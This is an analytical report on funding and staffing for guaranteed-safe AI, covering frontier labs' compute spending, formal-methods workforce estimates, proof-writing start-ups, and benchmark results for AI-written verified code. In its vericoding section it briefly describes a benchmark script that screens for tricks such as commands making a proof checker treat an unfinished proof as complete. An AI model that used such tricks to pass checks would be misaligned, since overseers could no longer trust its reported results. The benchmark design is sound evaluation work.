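Much of this money pays for machines that other companies will use. Anthropic has committed about $121bn to Google's cloud, for example, so adding Alphabet's capital expenditure to Anthropic's compute costs would count some chips twice. Google and Meta also use AI computing for products other than their frontier models. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

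Chip counts allow a rough estimate of what Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spends on compute. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these units at the end of 2025, and DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million. OpenAI's compute budget was about $17bn, or $10,000 per unit. At the same cost, DeepMind's compute would have been worth between $10bn and $25bn in 2025, or about $7bn to $17bn for research if two-thirds of its capacity went to research.

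This is only a guess at the scale. Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay another company's profit margin on them, so its cost per unit may be lower. DeepMind may also split its machines between research and customers quite differently from OpenAI.

Meta's spending on compute is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks Meta's AI laboratory probably did not have the most compute in 2025. By the same method, this suggests that its compute cost less than $25bn, but there is no good basis for a lower limit. For both companies, capital expenditure is best reported separately, as a measure of how much AI infrastructure they are building.

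### What the companies disclose about safety

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their spending by function, such as serving customers, research and development, and sales. Neither has safety as a main cost category. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, alongside work that makes models more capable.

Anthropic tells investors a lot about safety in words. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. In its first filing, 94 of the 335 pages cover risks to the business, including that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger further safety rules.

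These statements describe obligations that could be expensive, but they do not say how much they would cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and largely critical reading of the filing, thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. None of his ten main conclusions includes a safety budget. He also notes that Anthropic will keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the development of its models only if the rest of the industry does too. Slowing development would probably cost far more than hosting evaluators.

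Safety spending is difficult to separate from other spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A researcher who studies why a model gives false answers may improve both its safety and its performance, and if the work runs on shared machines, any division of the cost would be partly arbitrary. This is a good reason to be cautious about a single percentage, but companies could still publish how much compute they allocate to teams whose main job is safety and how many full-time staff those teams have, along with the definition they used.

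Without such figures, the possible range is very wide. At Anthropic's rate for the first half of 2026, 1% of research compute would be about $120m a year and 10% about $1.2bn. Either sum would matter to a field where philanthropists gave $550m in 2025, but the accounts don't show which is closer to the actual amount. Estimates for Google and Meta are harder still, because outsiders would first have to work out what the companies spend on developing models.

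The OpenAI Foundation's grants are philanthropy, not company safety spending. Anthropic's $2bn charge for matching donations is not safety spending either, because the money is not earmarked for safety, though some of it may eventually support safety research.

Even a complete safety budget would not show how much the companies spend on guarantees, because most of it could go on testing models and training them to behave well, which are not guaranteed-safe AI research as defined earlier. A company would need to report its spending on specifications, world models and proofs separately, and say whether the proofs concerned the safety of its AI systems or their ability to do mathematics.

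## Formal-methods specialists and the machine-learning workforce

Probably a few thousand people worldwide do research in formal methods, and perhaps a couple of hundred of them could lead a verification project as large as seL4. Machine learning is 10 to 50 times bigger by most measures. These numbers are rough because nobody seems to have taken a census of formal-methods specialists. Existing counts come from conferences, proof libraries and a few employers, and each misses different people.

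### Tool users and proof engineers

The term "formal-methods specialist" loosely covers both programmers who have learned to use a verification tool and people who can run a large verification project, but the two are not interchangeable.

Programmers can use automated verifiers such as Dafny and Verus. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) explains that the user annotates a program and the tool constructs the proof. For the water tank described earlier, the user would annotate the pump's control loop with the safe limits, and the tool would check both cases. A good software engineer can probably learn to use these tools on the job.

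Proof engineers work on the proofs that automated tools can't complete. They use proof assistants and have to find the argument themselves or guide the software (increasingly an AI model) towards it. Leading a large project also takes the skill to decide which properties are worth proving, divide the proof into parts that several people can work on, and choose definitions that will still make sense after the code changes. A bad definition at the start can force the whole team to redo its proofs.

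Some proof engineers begin in formal methods and then learn to build real software. Others are experienced engineers who learn verification for one project, and few of them appear on conference author lists.

### Conference authors and attendance

CAV (Computer Aided Verification) is a leading conference on automatic verification. Its 2026 proceedings, *Computer Aided Verification* (2026), contain 81 papers chosen from 319 submissions, and its *Accepted Papers* page lists about 337 different authors. ITP (Interactive Theorem Proving) is the main conference for proof assistants. Its 2026 proceedings, *17th International Conference on Interactive Theorem Proving* (2026), contain 34 papers by about 92 people, chosen from 130 submissions.

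CAV and ITP had about 420 authors between them, counting once the five people who wrote papers for both. The field is at least that large, because each conference rejected about three-quarters of its submissions, and many specialists publish elsewhere, such as at the FM (Formal Methods) conference, or publish nothing in a given year.

The overlap also allows a crude estimate of the total number of specialists, using the mark-and-recapture method ecologists use to count fish. Of the 92 ITP authors, 5 (5.4%) are also among the 337 CAV authors. If ITP's authors were a random sample of all specialists, CAV's 337 would also be 5.4% of the total, which would then be about 6,200.

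This estimate is probably too high. People who work on proof assistants tend to publish at ITP and people who build automatic tools at CAV, so the two lists share fewer names than random samples would. The estimate also depends on very few matches. Three shared names would have given a total of 10,300, and eight would have given 3,900.

Attendance suggests a similar scale. Both conferences took place in Lisbon in July 2026 as part of the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC). INESC-ID's *FLoC 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,100 participants from 70 countries, a record. Eight other conferences shared the event, some on subjects such as constraint programming and knowledge representation, and many of their attendees would not call themselves verification specialists. But FM was not part of FLoC, and most proof engineers in industry have no particular reason to travel to a logic conference.

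### Proof libraries

Isabelle and Lean each have a large public library of machine-checked proofs. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics* page gives 607 authors for Isabelle's archive, and the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* gives 588 contributors to Lean's mathematical library, mathlib. Some people have probably contributed to both, so the two libraries have at most about 1,200 contributors in total.

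These totals are cumulative, so they include people who stopped contributing years ago. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, noticed that mathlib's list of contributors kept growing while the number of lines they added each month did not. One explanation he offered was that for every new contributor, an old one stopped. Some totals may also be too low. When the count stood at around 300 in January 2024, Levinson (2024), in *Number of contributors to mathlib*, suspected that it covered only the library's current version.

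Having written a proof for a library also doesn't necessarily mean someone can verify software. Mathlib covers mathematics, and many of its contributors have probably never proved anything about a program. Isabelle's archive is more mixed and includes computer science and logic as well as mathematics and physics.

The libraries also leave out some of the most relevant people. In the 2025 talk *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, Eberl, one of the archive's editors, uses "dark matter" for public projects outside the archive, including seL4. Private projects at companies such as Apple and Amazon are also outside it, and the editors know little about them.

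### Employers

Amazon, which uses formal methods on its cloud services, employs at least 38 people who do this kind of work, based on conference author lists. One paper at CAV 2026 has 29 authors from Amazon Web Services, another has one, and at least eight more Amazon staff are listed as authors at ITP. Amazon probably employs many more, since most staff do not publish in any given year.

This method hardly works for other employers. CAV's list includes eight people from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three from Google and two from Galois. Galois has worked on formal methods for DARPA for years, so its count of two authors is a poor measure of its size.

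Chip companies may employ more verification specialists than universities do. SemiWiki, a trade publication, estimates that the chip designer Arm spends $100m to $150m a year on verification, and that Intel and AMD probably spend much more. At $250,000 per person per year, roughly the rate for the seL4 proof, Arm's budget would pay for 400 to 600 people. However, chip companies use "verification" to mean simulation and testing as well as proof, and part of the money goes on machines and software licences, so the number of people at Arm who write proofs could be a small fraction of that.

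*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel et al., 2020) collected answers from 130 prominent experts, including three Turing Award winners, on research, industry and education. The survey is sometimes useful for identifying experts, but not for estimating the size of the workforce. It sought the views of well-known people, so it shows only that the field had at least 130 senior figures.

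Taken together, these counts make a few thousand publishing specialists plausible, with an unknown number in industry on top.

### How many could lead a large proof?

Far fewer people have worked on a very large proof. Eberl reports that half the entries in Isabelle's archive have between 1,200 and 7,000 lines and 98% have fewer than 30,000, so only about 20 are longer. Even 30,000 lines is less than a fifth of the length of the seL4 proof. Ammann writes in her cybersecurity call for ARIA that CompCert, a verified compiler, took about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years.

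The ITP proceedings also list the conference's reviewers, who need to know proof assistants well enough to judge other people's work. Counting each author and reviewer once gives about 200 people. Not all of them could lead a large project, since some are students and others are mathematicians. But the list leaves out leaders in industry and people who skipped the conference that year, so 200 seems a reasonable guess for the number of potential leaders worldwide, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

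At the old rate of 12 to 27 person-years for a proof the size of seL4's, 200 formal-methods specialists doing nothing else would finish only 7 to 17 such proofs a year.

A single company can also occupy a noticeable share of formal-methods specialists. An invited talk at ITP on Amazon's verification of a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, has 11 authors. One is Lawrence Paulson, a central figure in Isabelle's development, and at least seven belong to Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group.

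### The same counts for machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had about 26,400 registrants at its 2025 meeting in San Diego and Mexico City and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (NeurIPS fact sheet, 2025). Its 25% acceptance rate was almost the same as CAV's and ITP's, so the numbers of papers are fairly easy to compare.

The NeurIPS fact sheet does not include a count of authors. CAV had about 4.2 distinct authors per paper and ITP had 2.7. At those rates, NeurIPS would have had between 14,300 and 22,000 authors. The true figure could fall outside this range because machine-learning papers often have long author lists, which would raise the total, and many researchers appear on several papers, which would lower it.

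| Measure | Formal methods | Machine learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | FLoC, 2,100 | NeurIPS, 26,400 | 13 |
| Authors | CAV and ITP, 420 | NeurIPS, 14,300–22,000 (estimate) | 34–52 |
| Accepted papers | CAV and ITP, 115 | NeurIPS, 5,290 | 46 |
| Submissions | CAV and ITP, 449 | NeurIPS, 21,575 | 48 |
| Submissions, proof assistants only | ITP, 130 | NeurIPS, 21,575 | 166 |
| Reviewers, proof assistants only | ITP, 124 | NeurIPS, 21,921 | 177 |

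The attendance ratio is too low because it compares FLoC, which combined ten conferences, with NeurIPS alone. The author and paper ratios also leave out conferences in both fields, including FM and other verification conferences as well as ICML, another very large machine-learning conference. Since machine learning is the bigger field, these omissions probably exclude more people from the machine-learning count.

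For researchers in general, then, 13 to 50 is a fair range. The last two rows are more relevant to guaranteed-safe AI work that needs a proof assistant. The pool of experienced proof engineers is more than 150 times smaller than the pool a machine-learning team can hire from.

Frontier companies' research staff are harder to compare because many do not publish. OpenAI spent $8.6bn on research in 2025, excluding money that went to Microsoft. If all of it paid for researchers at $1m to $2m each, OpenAI had 4,300 to 8,600 of them. This is a loose upper limit, and the real number is probably much lower, since some of the money will have gone on things other than pay.

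### What a £3m grant buys

Pay in the two fields differs by less than many people might expect in cash, and by much more once shares are included.

The seL4 proof took 12 person-years and cost roughly $3m, or $250,000 per person-year. That is about £190,000 at $1.30 to the pound, not adjusted for inflation. A university researcher may cost less. The table below assumes £130,000 a year including overheads, though senior staff cost more.

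ARIA is more generous. Its 12-month cybersecurity grant of £3m leaves a team of four about £450,000 per person after £1.2m for compute.

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $2.4bn a year on cash pay and benefits and $4.4bn on stock. Assuming for illustration that it has 5,000 employees, it spends an average of about £370,000 per employee on cash pay and benefits, or £1.05m including stock. With 4,000 employees, both averages would be a quarter higher. A leading researcher could cost several times as much.

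| Cost basis | One person for a year | People from £3m | People after £1.2m for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher (assumed) | £130,000 | 23 | 14 |
| seL4 verification team | £190,000 | 16 | 9 |
| Anthropic average, without stock | £370,000 | 8 | 5 |
| ARIA cybersecurity team of four | £450,000 | 7 | 4 |
| Anthropic average, with stock | £1.05m | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Industrial proof engineers probably cost somewhere between the seL4 team and the Anthropic average with stock, depending on the employer.

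ARIA's budget per person is thus in the same range as Anthropic's average cash cost per employee, although ARIA's figure also has to cover overheads and equipment. It is far below Anthropic's total once stock is included. A public programme could match a specialist's salary at a frontier company and still offer less than half the total pay, at least while the company's shares hold their value. Some specialists will accept lower pay for work they consider more important, but others won't.

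### People working on guarantees for AI

Most formal-methods specialists do not work on AI. Judging by titles, five of the 81 papers at CAV 2026 are about verifying neural networks, and they have 20 authors between them, or 6% of the total. Three others are close to what Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. One presents a tool for verifying probabilistic world models, another covers "shields" that keep an agent's actions within safety limits, and the third gives guarantees for a system that works out an object's position from sensor data. Including these three raises the share to about 10%.

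Researchers who apply formal methods to machine learning mostly prove properties of individual components, such as a network that labels parts of an image. Few would describe their work as guaranteed-safe AI, but they have many of the skills it requires.

Funding gives a better estimate than conference papers of the number of people working specifically on guaranteed-safe AI. Safeguarded AI costs about £17m a year, which would pay for roughly 40 to 90 full-time people at £190,000 to £450,000 each. LawZero had another 15 staff at its launch. Allowing for its growth since then and for a few small non-profits, between 50 and 150 people probably work full-time on guaranteed-safe AI. The total number of people involved is higher, because many academics spend only a day or two a week on such projects.

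Philanthropists gave $550m to AI safety in 2025, enough for 2,200 people at $250,000 each. But donors also paid for policy work, training courses and computing, so they may have supported closer to 1,000 technical researchers. On that guess, people working on guarantees are equivalent to 5–15% of philanthropically funded technical safety researchers. Including safety staff at frontier companies would lower the percentage, but the companies do not publish comparable counts.

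A single company may outnumber the narrow circle by about as much as the machine-learning workforce outnumbers formal-methods specialists. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, well below the ceiling estimated above, its research staff would be 13 to 40 times as large as the circle.

### Training and recruitment

Proof engineers traditionally train by taking a doctorate in a group that uses proof assistants, and the degree usually takes three to six years. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme runs for three and a half years. A student who starts in autumn 2026 will finish around 2030, more than two years after the programme ends. ARIA's grants therefore have to attract people who already have the skills, or pay to retrain people from nearby fields.

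A career review quoted in *High impact careers in formal verification* recommends other routes into the field, either studying it at university or learning it independently after a computing degree. Independent study has become more realistic as proof assistants have gained large online communities. According to the Lean community's 2021 review, the mathlib library had 132 contributors at the end of 2020 and 209 a year later. It now has 588. Even allowing for those who have left, several hundred people have learned enough Lean to contribute to a demanding library, and some could presumably learn to verify software.

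University courses have not always taught the most useful tools. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) cites a 2004 survey of European courses in which the most popular notations and languages were Z, B, SML, CSP and Haskell, none of which is a proof assistant. Today's courses may be very different, but people who studied then are now at an age when they might lead large projects.

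Companies can also train their own staff. SemiWiki describes a hardware-verification firm whose two leaders have long experience of formal methods. The rest of the technical team are mathematicians, physicists and chip designers whom the firm trained from scratch. The article is favourable coverage of a business, so it may understate how hard the training was. Still, it suggests that a team needs only a few experts at the start, at least for hardware, where much of the proof work is automatic.

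Engineers seem willing to learn formal methods. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) summarises the 216 participants in the 2018 survey as favourable to formal methods if given enough training and tool support. People who already like formal methods are more likely to answer a survey about them, so the survey probably overstates enthusiasm among engineers in general.

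Participants in the same survey were motivated to use formal methods more by their own interest than by regulation. This is encouraging for recruitment, but if few employers have to use formal methods, there will be fewer permanent jobs for people who learn them.

It is hard to tell how many verification experts frontier companies have already hired. None of CAV's 2026 authors listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta as an employer, and the three from Google wrote about network protocols. This is weak evidence, because an expert who joins a frontier company may stop publishing. Movement towards AI work is easier to see at other technology companies. Amazon's 29-author paper is about translating ordinary language into formal logic and verifying the result, and NVIDIA's eight authors wrote about the safety of machine-learning software in cars. This work makes the companies' specialists unavailable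 to ARIA, and neither company had to recruit from a university for that to happen.

### Are people or money the tighter limit?

Advocates of provable safety often name talent as a bottleneck, and there is a good argument for this in the UK. Ammann's call is for teams that combine expertise in security, systems engineering, formal methods and AI-assisted programming. Few people have all four, and ARIA set up an online platform where applicants could look for partners with the skills they lacked. ARIA also typically requires most of the work to take place in the UK. About 25 authors at CAV in 2026 listed a British university as an affiliation, and at least 10 more did so at ITP.

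ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects need 16 to 32 technical people in total, equivalent to about half or more of all the British university authors at the CAV and ITP conferences. The pool of candidates is larger than that, because most specialists do not publish at either conference every year and the teams also need people from other fields. Even so, a second programme of the same size would compete with the first for many of the same people.

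Evidence from actual funding calls is more encouraging. ARIA funded more cybersecurity projects than it had planned, which would be unlikely if good applicants were severely scarce. The AI for Math Fund could choose about one applicant in ten. Many may have been weak, and most were presumably interested in mathematics, but the fund did not lack applicants. The statement in ARIA's call that it will stay open until it finds suitable teams should not count as evidence of a shortage, because ARIA wrote it before anyone had applied.

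The best evidence would be how many qualified applicants funders turned away and how long specialist posts stay empty. Neither figure seems to be available for the field.

Some apparent shortages of people are also shortages of jobs. Isabelle has about 15 active maintainers. Eberl describes useful material scattered across its archive because the few people who can move it to the right place are busy with other things. Paulson, who did most of this work, has retired. So has Tobias Nipkow, whose Munich group hosts the servers that test the archive and is due to close. Eberl asks who will host, maintain and pay for the system in the future, and suggests a non-profit funded by companies that use it. Funding a few permanent jobs might solve much of the problem.

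Machine learning shows how quickly a research field can grow when jobs and money arrive. NeurIPS had 1,676 attendees in 2012, 8,008 in 2017 and about 26,400 in 2025, many of them from other subjects. Formal methods may not be able to repeat this, since enormous commercial success funded machine learning's growth, and attending a conference is much easier than becoming an expert. Still, a 2012 count of machine learning's talent pool would have been far too low by 2017.

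The supply of qualified people therefore limits how fast guaranteed-safe AI can grow, but it is a poor reason to give the field no more money. An extra £100m a year for staff would pay for about 220 people at £450,000 each. If one in five had to be an experienced leader, the new teams would need 44 leaders, more than a fifth of the 200 or so who may exist. Some would come from Amazon or other verification projects, and part of the money would raise everyone's pay instead of adding staff. An extra £10m a year would require only four or five leaders, which seems manageable.

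Training doctoral students costs much less than employing staff at a frontier AI company. If a doctoral student costs £40,000 a year for four years (an assumed figure), £3m would pay for nearly 19 doctorates, but less than three years of an average Anthropic employee's time, including stock. A funder who expects to need proof engineers in 2031 could start training them now. The risk is that AI will be writing most proofs by then, in which case the students would need to know how to choose specifications and judge what a proof establishes.

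## Companies building AI that writes proofs

Since September 2024, investors have put about $605m into six start-ups whose AI writes proofs for a computer to check. Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do similar work in-house. Most of the venture money has gone to companies that began with mathematics, and none of the six clearly sells a guarantee about how an AI system behaves. Their tools could still greatly help guaranteed-safe AI if they can do the work of proof engineers, who are scarce.

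### The money raised

Harmonic, which Robinhood's chief executive Vlad Tenev co-founded, has raised the most money of these companies. Its model, Aristotle, writes proofs in Lean. SVDaily's *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025) lists three rounds worth $295m in total, the last of them $120m at a valuation of $1.45bn. According to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026), Nvidia joined that round in January 2026, so its investment is probably part of the $120m.

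Axiom Math raised $200m at a $1.6bn valuation in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The company was a year old at the time.

In October, &Truth raised $70m from unnamed "AI-safety and venture-capital leaders" (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). This is the largest round for a company that started with software, and it is almost as large as ARIA's entire commitment of $74m to $80m to Safeguarded AI.

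The other three companies are smaller. Pramaana Labs (2026) announced $27m in funding to prove that AI's answers about subjects such as tax are correct, and Lanyon AI (2026) announced $10.6m for scientific software. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports $2.2m for Sequent, a London company that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Tallinn therefore supports this kind of work as an investor as well as a donor.

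| Company | Raised | Latest round | What its AI proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295m | November 2025 | Mathematics, and now software and chip designs |
| Axiom Math | $200m | March 2026 | Mathematics |
| &Truth | $70m | October 2026 | Software |
| Pramaana Labs | $27m | June 2026 | Answers to questions about tax, law and health |
| Lanyon AI | $10.6m | August 2026 | Scientific and technical software |
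| Sequent | $2.2m | November 2026 | Software |

Harmonic and Axiom account for 82% of the total. The companies raised about $310m of that total in 2026 but may take years to spend it, so it is closer to committed money than to yearly spending.

The total is also a minimum, because it leaves out two other companies in the field, Theorem and Logical Intelligence. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Theorem and Anthropic have both used AI to find vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The field is small enough that Logical Intelligence can be a serious competitor with few staff. It had only 16 in late 2025, including a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, according to Upstarts Media's *Math-Whiz Startups Push A New Way*.

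### Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Amazon already relies on proofs in its products. Its cloud business rewrote and verified the software that decides what each user is allowed to do, which runs a billion times a second, according to *ATLAS* (2025). Amazon also employs Leo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean. He is a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business and chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, according to Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026).

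The same few specialists are involved in several of these companies and projects. Lean FRO (2026) lists six people on the steering committee of CSLib, a computer-science library for Lean, and five of them have a post at Amazon or DeepMind. One of the five, Clark Barrett, also co-founded &Truth, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. &Truth is building on CSLib. Another of the five, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, was an early backer of Pramaana. These companies compete with public programmes for people, but much of what they build on is open source, so ARIA's teams can use it too.

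DeepMind works on both mathematics and software. Its AlphaProof Nexus system solved old mathematical problems at a cost of about $200 each, according to *Formal verification, explained* by deeptechstars. Its most important software project is a proof about the messaging app Signal, discussed below.

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, many with Lean proofs, and withdrew three of them within ten days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation had committed $15m in money and resources to have mathematicians evaluate research by AI. If all of that went to the remaining 719 manuscripts, it would be about $21,000 each, roughly 100 times what DeepMind reportedly spent on finding a proof. The comparison is loose because the $15m will also cover other research, but it suggests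 that expert evaluation may now cost far more than finding the proofs.

### Mathematics, software and AI behaviour

A mathematical proof needs no model of the outside world. Once someone has stated the theorem and defined its terms, a program can check the proof. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or around 2,100 lines per page. Nobody needs to read all of them as long as the definitions and theorem statements match the original.

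Newer results can be harder to judge. Axiom has since published 1.33 million lines of Lean on an extension of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The work builds on a method that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude used in a claimed proof of the hypothesis itself. Inc. Russia points out that Axiom's proof assumes three published theorems, and that specialists still have to check whether the Lean versions of those theorems match the originals.

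Software proofs also depend on the machine the program runs on. In October, Harmonic announced that Aristotle could now verify programs in C and chip designs in Verilog. An American fusion laboratory reports in CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that Aristotle took only four hours to recreate some of the lab's reactor control software from a single paper and a 254-word prompt. Proving that the reactor stays within safe limits would also require a model of the reactor.

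Pramaana checks individual answers. It first writes rules, such as the US tax code, in a formal language. When a user asks a question, the system translates it into a formal statement and looks for a proof of the answer. If it finds none, it shows the user which rule the answer breaks. The company claims its system has never verified a wrong answer. However, if the system mistranslated a question, its proof could be correct but answer a different question from the one the user asked.

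None of this guarantees the behaviour of an AI system that acts over a long period in unfamiliar circumstances. Logical Intelligence perhaps comes closest to aiming for that. It is developing a model called Kona for uses such as energy infrastructure and robotics, and says Kona maps out what is allowed and then searches for solutions within those limits. Kona's first public demonstration was sudoku, which is much easier to describe than a power grid because the rules fit in a few lines and nothing unexpected can happen.

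This commercial money belongs in the middle circle because it pays mainly for finding proofs, which is only part of what a guaranteed-safe system needs.

### How a model and a checker work together

In the basic method, a model proposes a program and a proof, a checker looks for errors, and the model uses the error messages to try again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *A benchmark for vericoding*. "Vericoding" is their name for having AI write verified code from a formal specification.

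One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires that if both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the result must too, and its value must equal the sum of theirs. The model writes the program and the proof. A script then looks for known tricks, such as a command that makes the checker assume the proof is finished. If the script finds none and the checker accepts the proof, the model has succeeded. Otherwise it gets the error messages and another try, up to five on most tasks.

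The full collection has 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny and Verus, which are automated verifiers, and Lean, which requires a more detailed proof. Bursuc and colleagues calculated their main success rates on about 6,900 tasks, after removing faulty ones and setting aside about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
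|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The first column contains the rates that ARIA and others usually quote. Nine models each tried every task at least five times, so a "success" could mean one correct answer in 45. This is less misleading than it sounds because the checker identifies the correct answer and the user can discard the other 44, although the user still pays for all 45.

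Models may have done worst in Lean because they had trained mostly on mathematics. They also received the state of an unfinished proof only five times, whereas a person working in Lean sees it constantly. In all three languages, the models were better at writing programs than proofs, and longer solutions failed more often. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how models would do on a whole operating system.

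### Newer benchmarks

Scores have risen quickly since then. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent Aleph had scored 100% on Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, and that the benchmark's creators had confirmed the result. Eight months earlier, Bursuc and colleagues had used the same set, and their nine models together solved 25% of it, while the best single model solved 15%. The results are not directly comparable, because Aleph is a specialised agent and probably used much more computing per task than the earlier models did in five tries. Even so, researchers can no longer use Verina to find the limits of the best systems.

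Logical Intelligence also reported scoring 94% on VeriSoftBench, which it describes as a test of real-world software verification, compared with 69% for Harmonic's Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Logical Intelligence chose which rivals to list, and Harmonic and Google have since developed their systems further.

Benchmarks also differ in how much of a proof engineer's job they cover. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) compares several. In DafnyBench, a model adds missing annotations to an existing program. In Verina, it writes the code, specification and proof. In Dalek Bench, it completes and repairs proofs inside a larger body of code, which is the closest of the three to daily work on a project like seL4.

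A high benchmark score may partly reflect undemanding specifications. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the CLEVER benchmark's designers avoided specifications that give away the program or accept an empty solution. When Bursuc and colleagues ran their nine models on CLEVER's tasks, the models together solved 8%, compared with 27% of Lean tasks overall.

### Results on real software

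The most ambitious result so far is DeepMind's proof about Signal, from November 2026. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the work. The agents first described in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory behave. People and agents then wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography, which led to 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program matches the specifications. Verifying the compiled program is harder than verifying the source code, but it rules out errors introduced by the compiler.

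The whole project took four weeks. In ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), DeepMind's researchers estimate that an expert team would have needed years.

The proof covers how two users set up a shared secret and how the software keeps changing their keys. It assumes that the low-level cryptography works and does not cover the rest of the app or the phone, so its scope is narrower than the headlines suggest. DeepMind had a head start because others had already verified parts of Signal. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes some of that work, in which the company helped analyse and improve one of the two mechanisms that DeepMind later verified.

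A smaller project gives a better idea of how much labour AI saves. Lean FRO reports that it took 27 working days with AI to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for digital contracts. A borrow checker stops programs from misusing references to data. Lean FRO estimates that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, a speedup of four to five times. Nobody tested this estimate by repeating the work without AI, but people who have just finished a proof are in a good position to make one.

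Another result suggests a far larger saving. Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher's tool verified part of Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. At the $250,000 per person-year used earlier for seL4, those specialists would have cost about $310,000. However, the report is second-hand, and the $500 presumably excludes the time spent building the tool. The researcher has since joined &Truth.

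### The cost of a verified line

The seL4 figures in Ammann's call, 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, are a useful baseline. That is 344 lines per person-year, or about one and a half per working day. At $250,000 per person-year, each line cost about $730. The lower estimate of 12 person-years for 8,700 lines gives 725 lines per person-year, at about half the cost per line.

Of the recent projects, Ebner's JavaScript engine is the easiest to set beside this, because its code size and its labour are both known.

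| Project | Lines of code | Human effort | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, higher estimate of effort | 9,300 | 27 person-years | 344 |
| seL4, lower estimate of effort | 8,700 | 12 person-years | 725 |
| SafeJIT, with AI | 6,500 | One researcher for four weeks | 84,500 |

On these figures, AI made verification 117 to 246 times more productive, but the estimate is too unreliable to use for budgeting. SafeJIT's proof establishes much less than seL4's, and Ebner had not yet released it for others to check. The SafeJIT figure also multiplies four weeks' work by 13, although effort tends to grow faster than project size, and it leaves out the cost of computing.

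Counting lines of proof would be even more misleading. SafeJIT has about 75 lines of proof for every line of code, four times seL4's ratio. AI can easily write long proofs, so a high line count may only mean that nobody tried to keep the proof short.

DeepMind's project cannot go in the table because the company did not disclose its cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The four-week duration is not enough to estimate the labor, which could be less than one person-year for a team of ten or nearly four for a team of 50.

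The time saved in the Move project is a safer guide for now. If AI made a project like seL4 four to five times faster, it would take five to seven person-years instead of 27. ARIA's largest cybersecurity teams have four people for 15 months, or five person-years, so repeating seL4 within one grant would be just about possible. That makes ARIA's decision to leave proof-writing to general-purpose models look reasonable.

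### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list is in order, and the checker will accept the proof. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Bursuc and colleagues found real cases of this when they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. They judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions, the model had therefore solved a different problem than intended. The models were not cheating when they gave trivial answers to trivial specifications. An AI reviewer had already compared the translations with the originals, so using a second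 model to check the first was not enough.

Some methods partly address this problem. *ATLAS* describes a pipeline that uses test cases to filter out bad specifications. In the sorting example, a test with the input 3, 1, 2 and the answer 1, 2, 3 would show that the specification also accepts an empty list. DeepMind ran a similar check on Signal by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. For each bug, its system proved that the altered code was insecure, which a trivial specification would not have allowed. The test was small, but every verification project could copy it.

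Lanyon's chief executive, Jonathan Gorard, warns about "misformalization", where the code and the proof do not match. To avoid this, Lanyon generates both from one specification. That should keep them consistent, but a language model writes the specification, so it can still be wrong.

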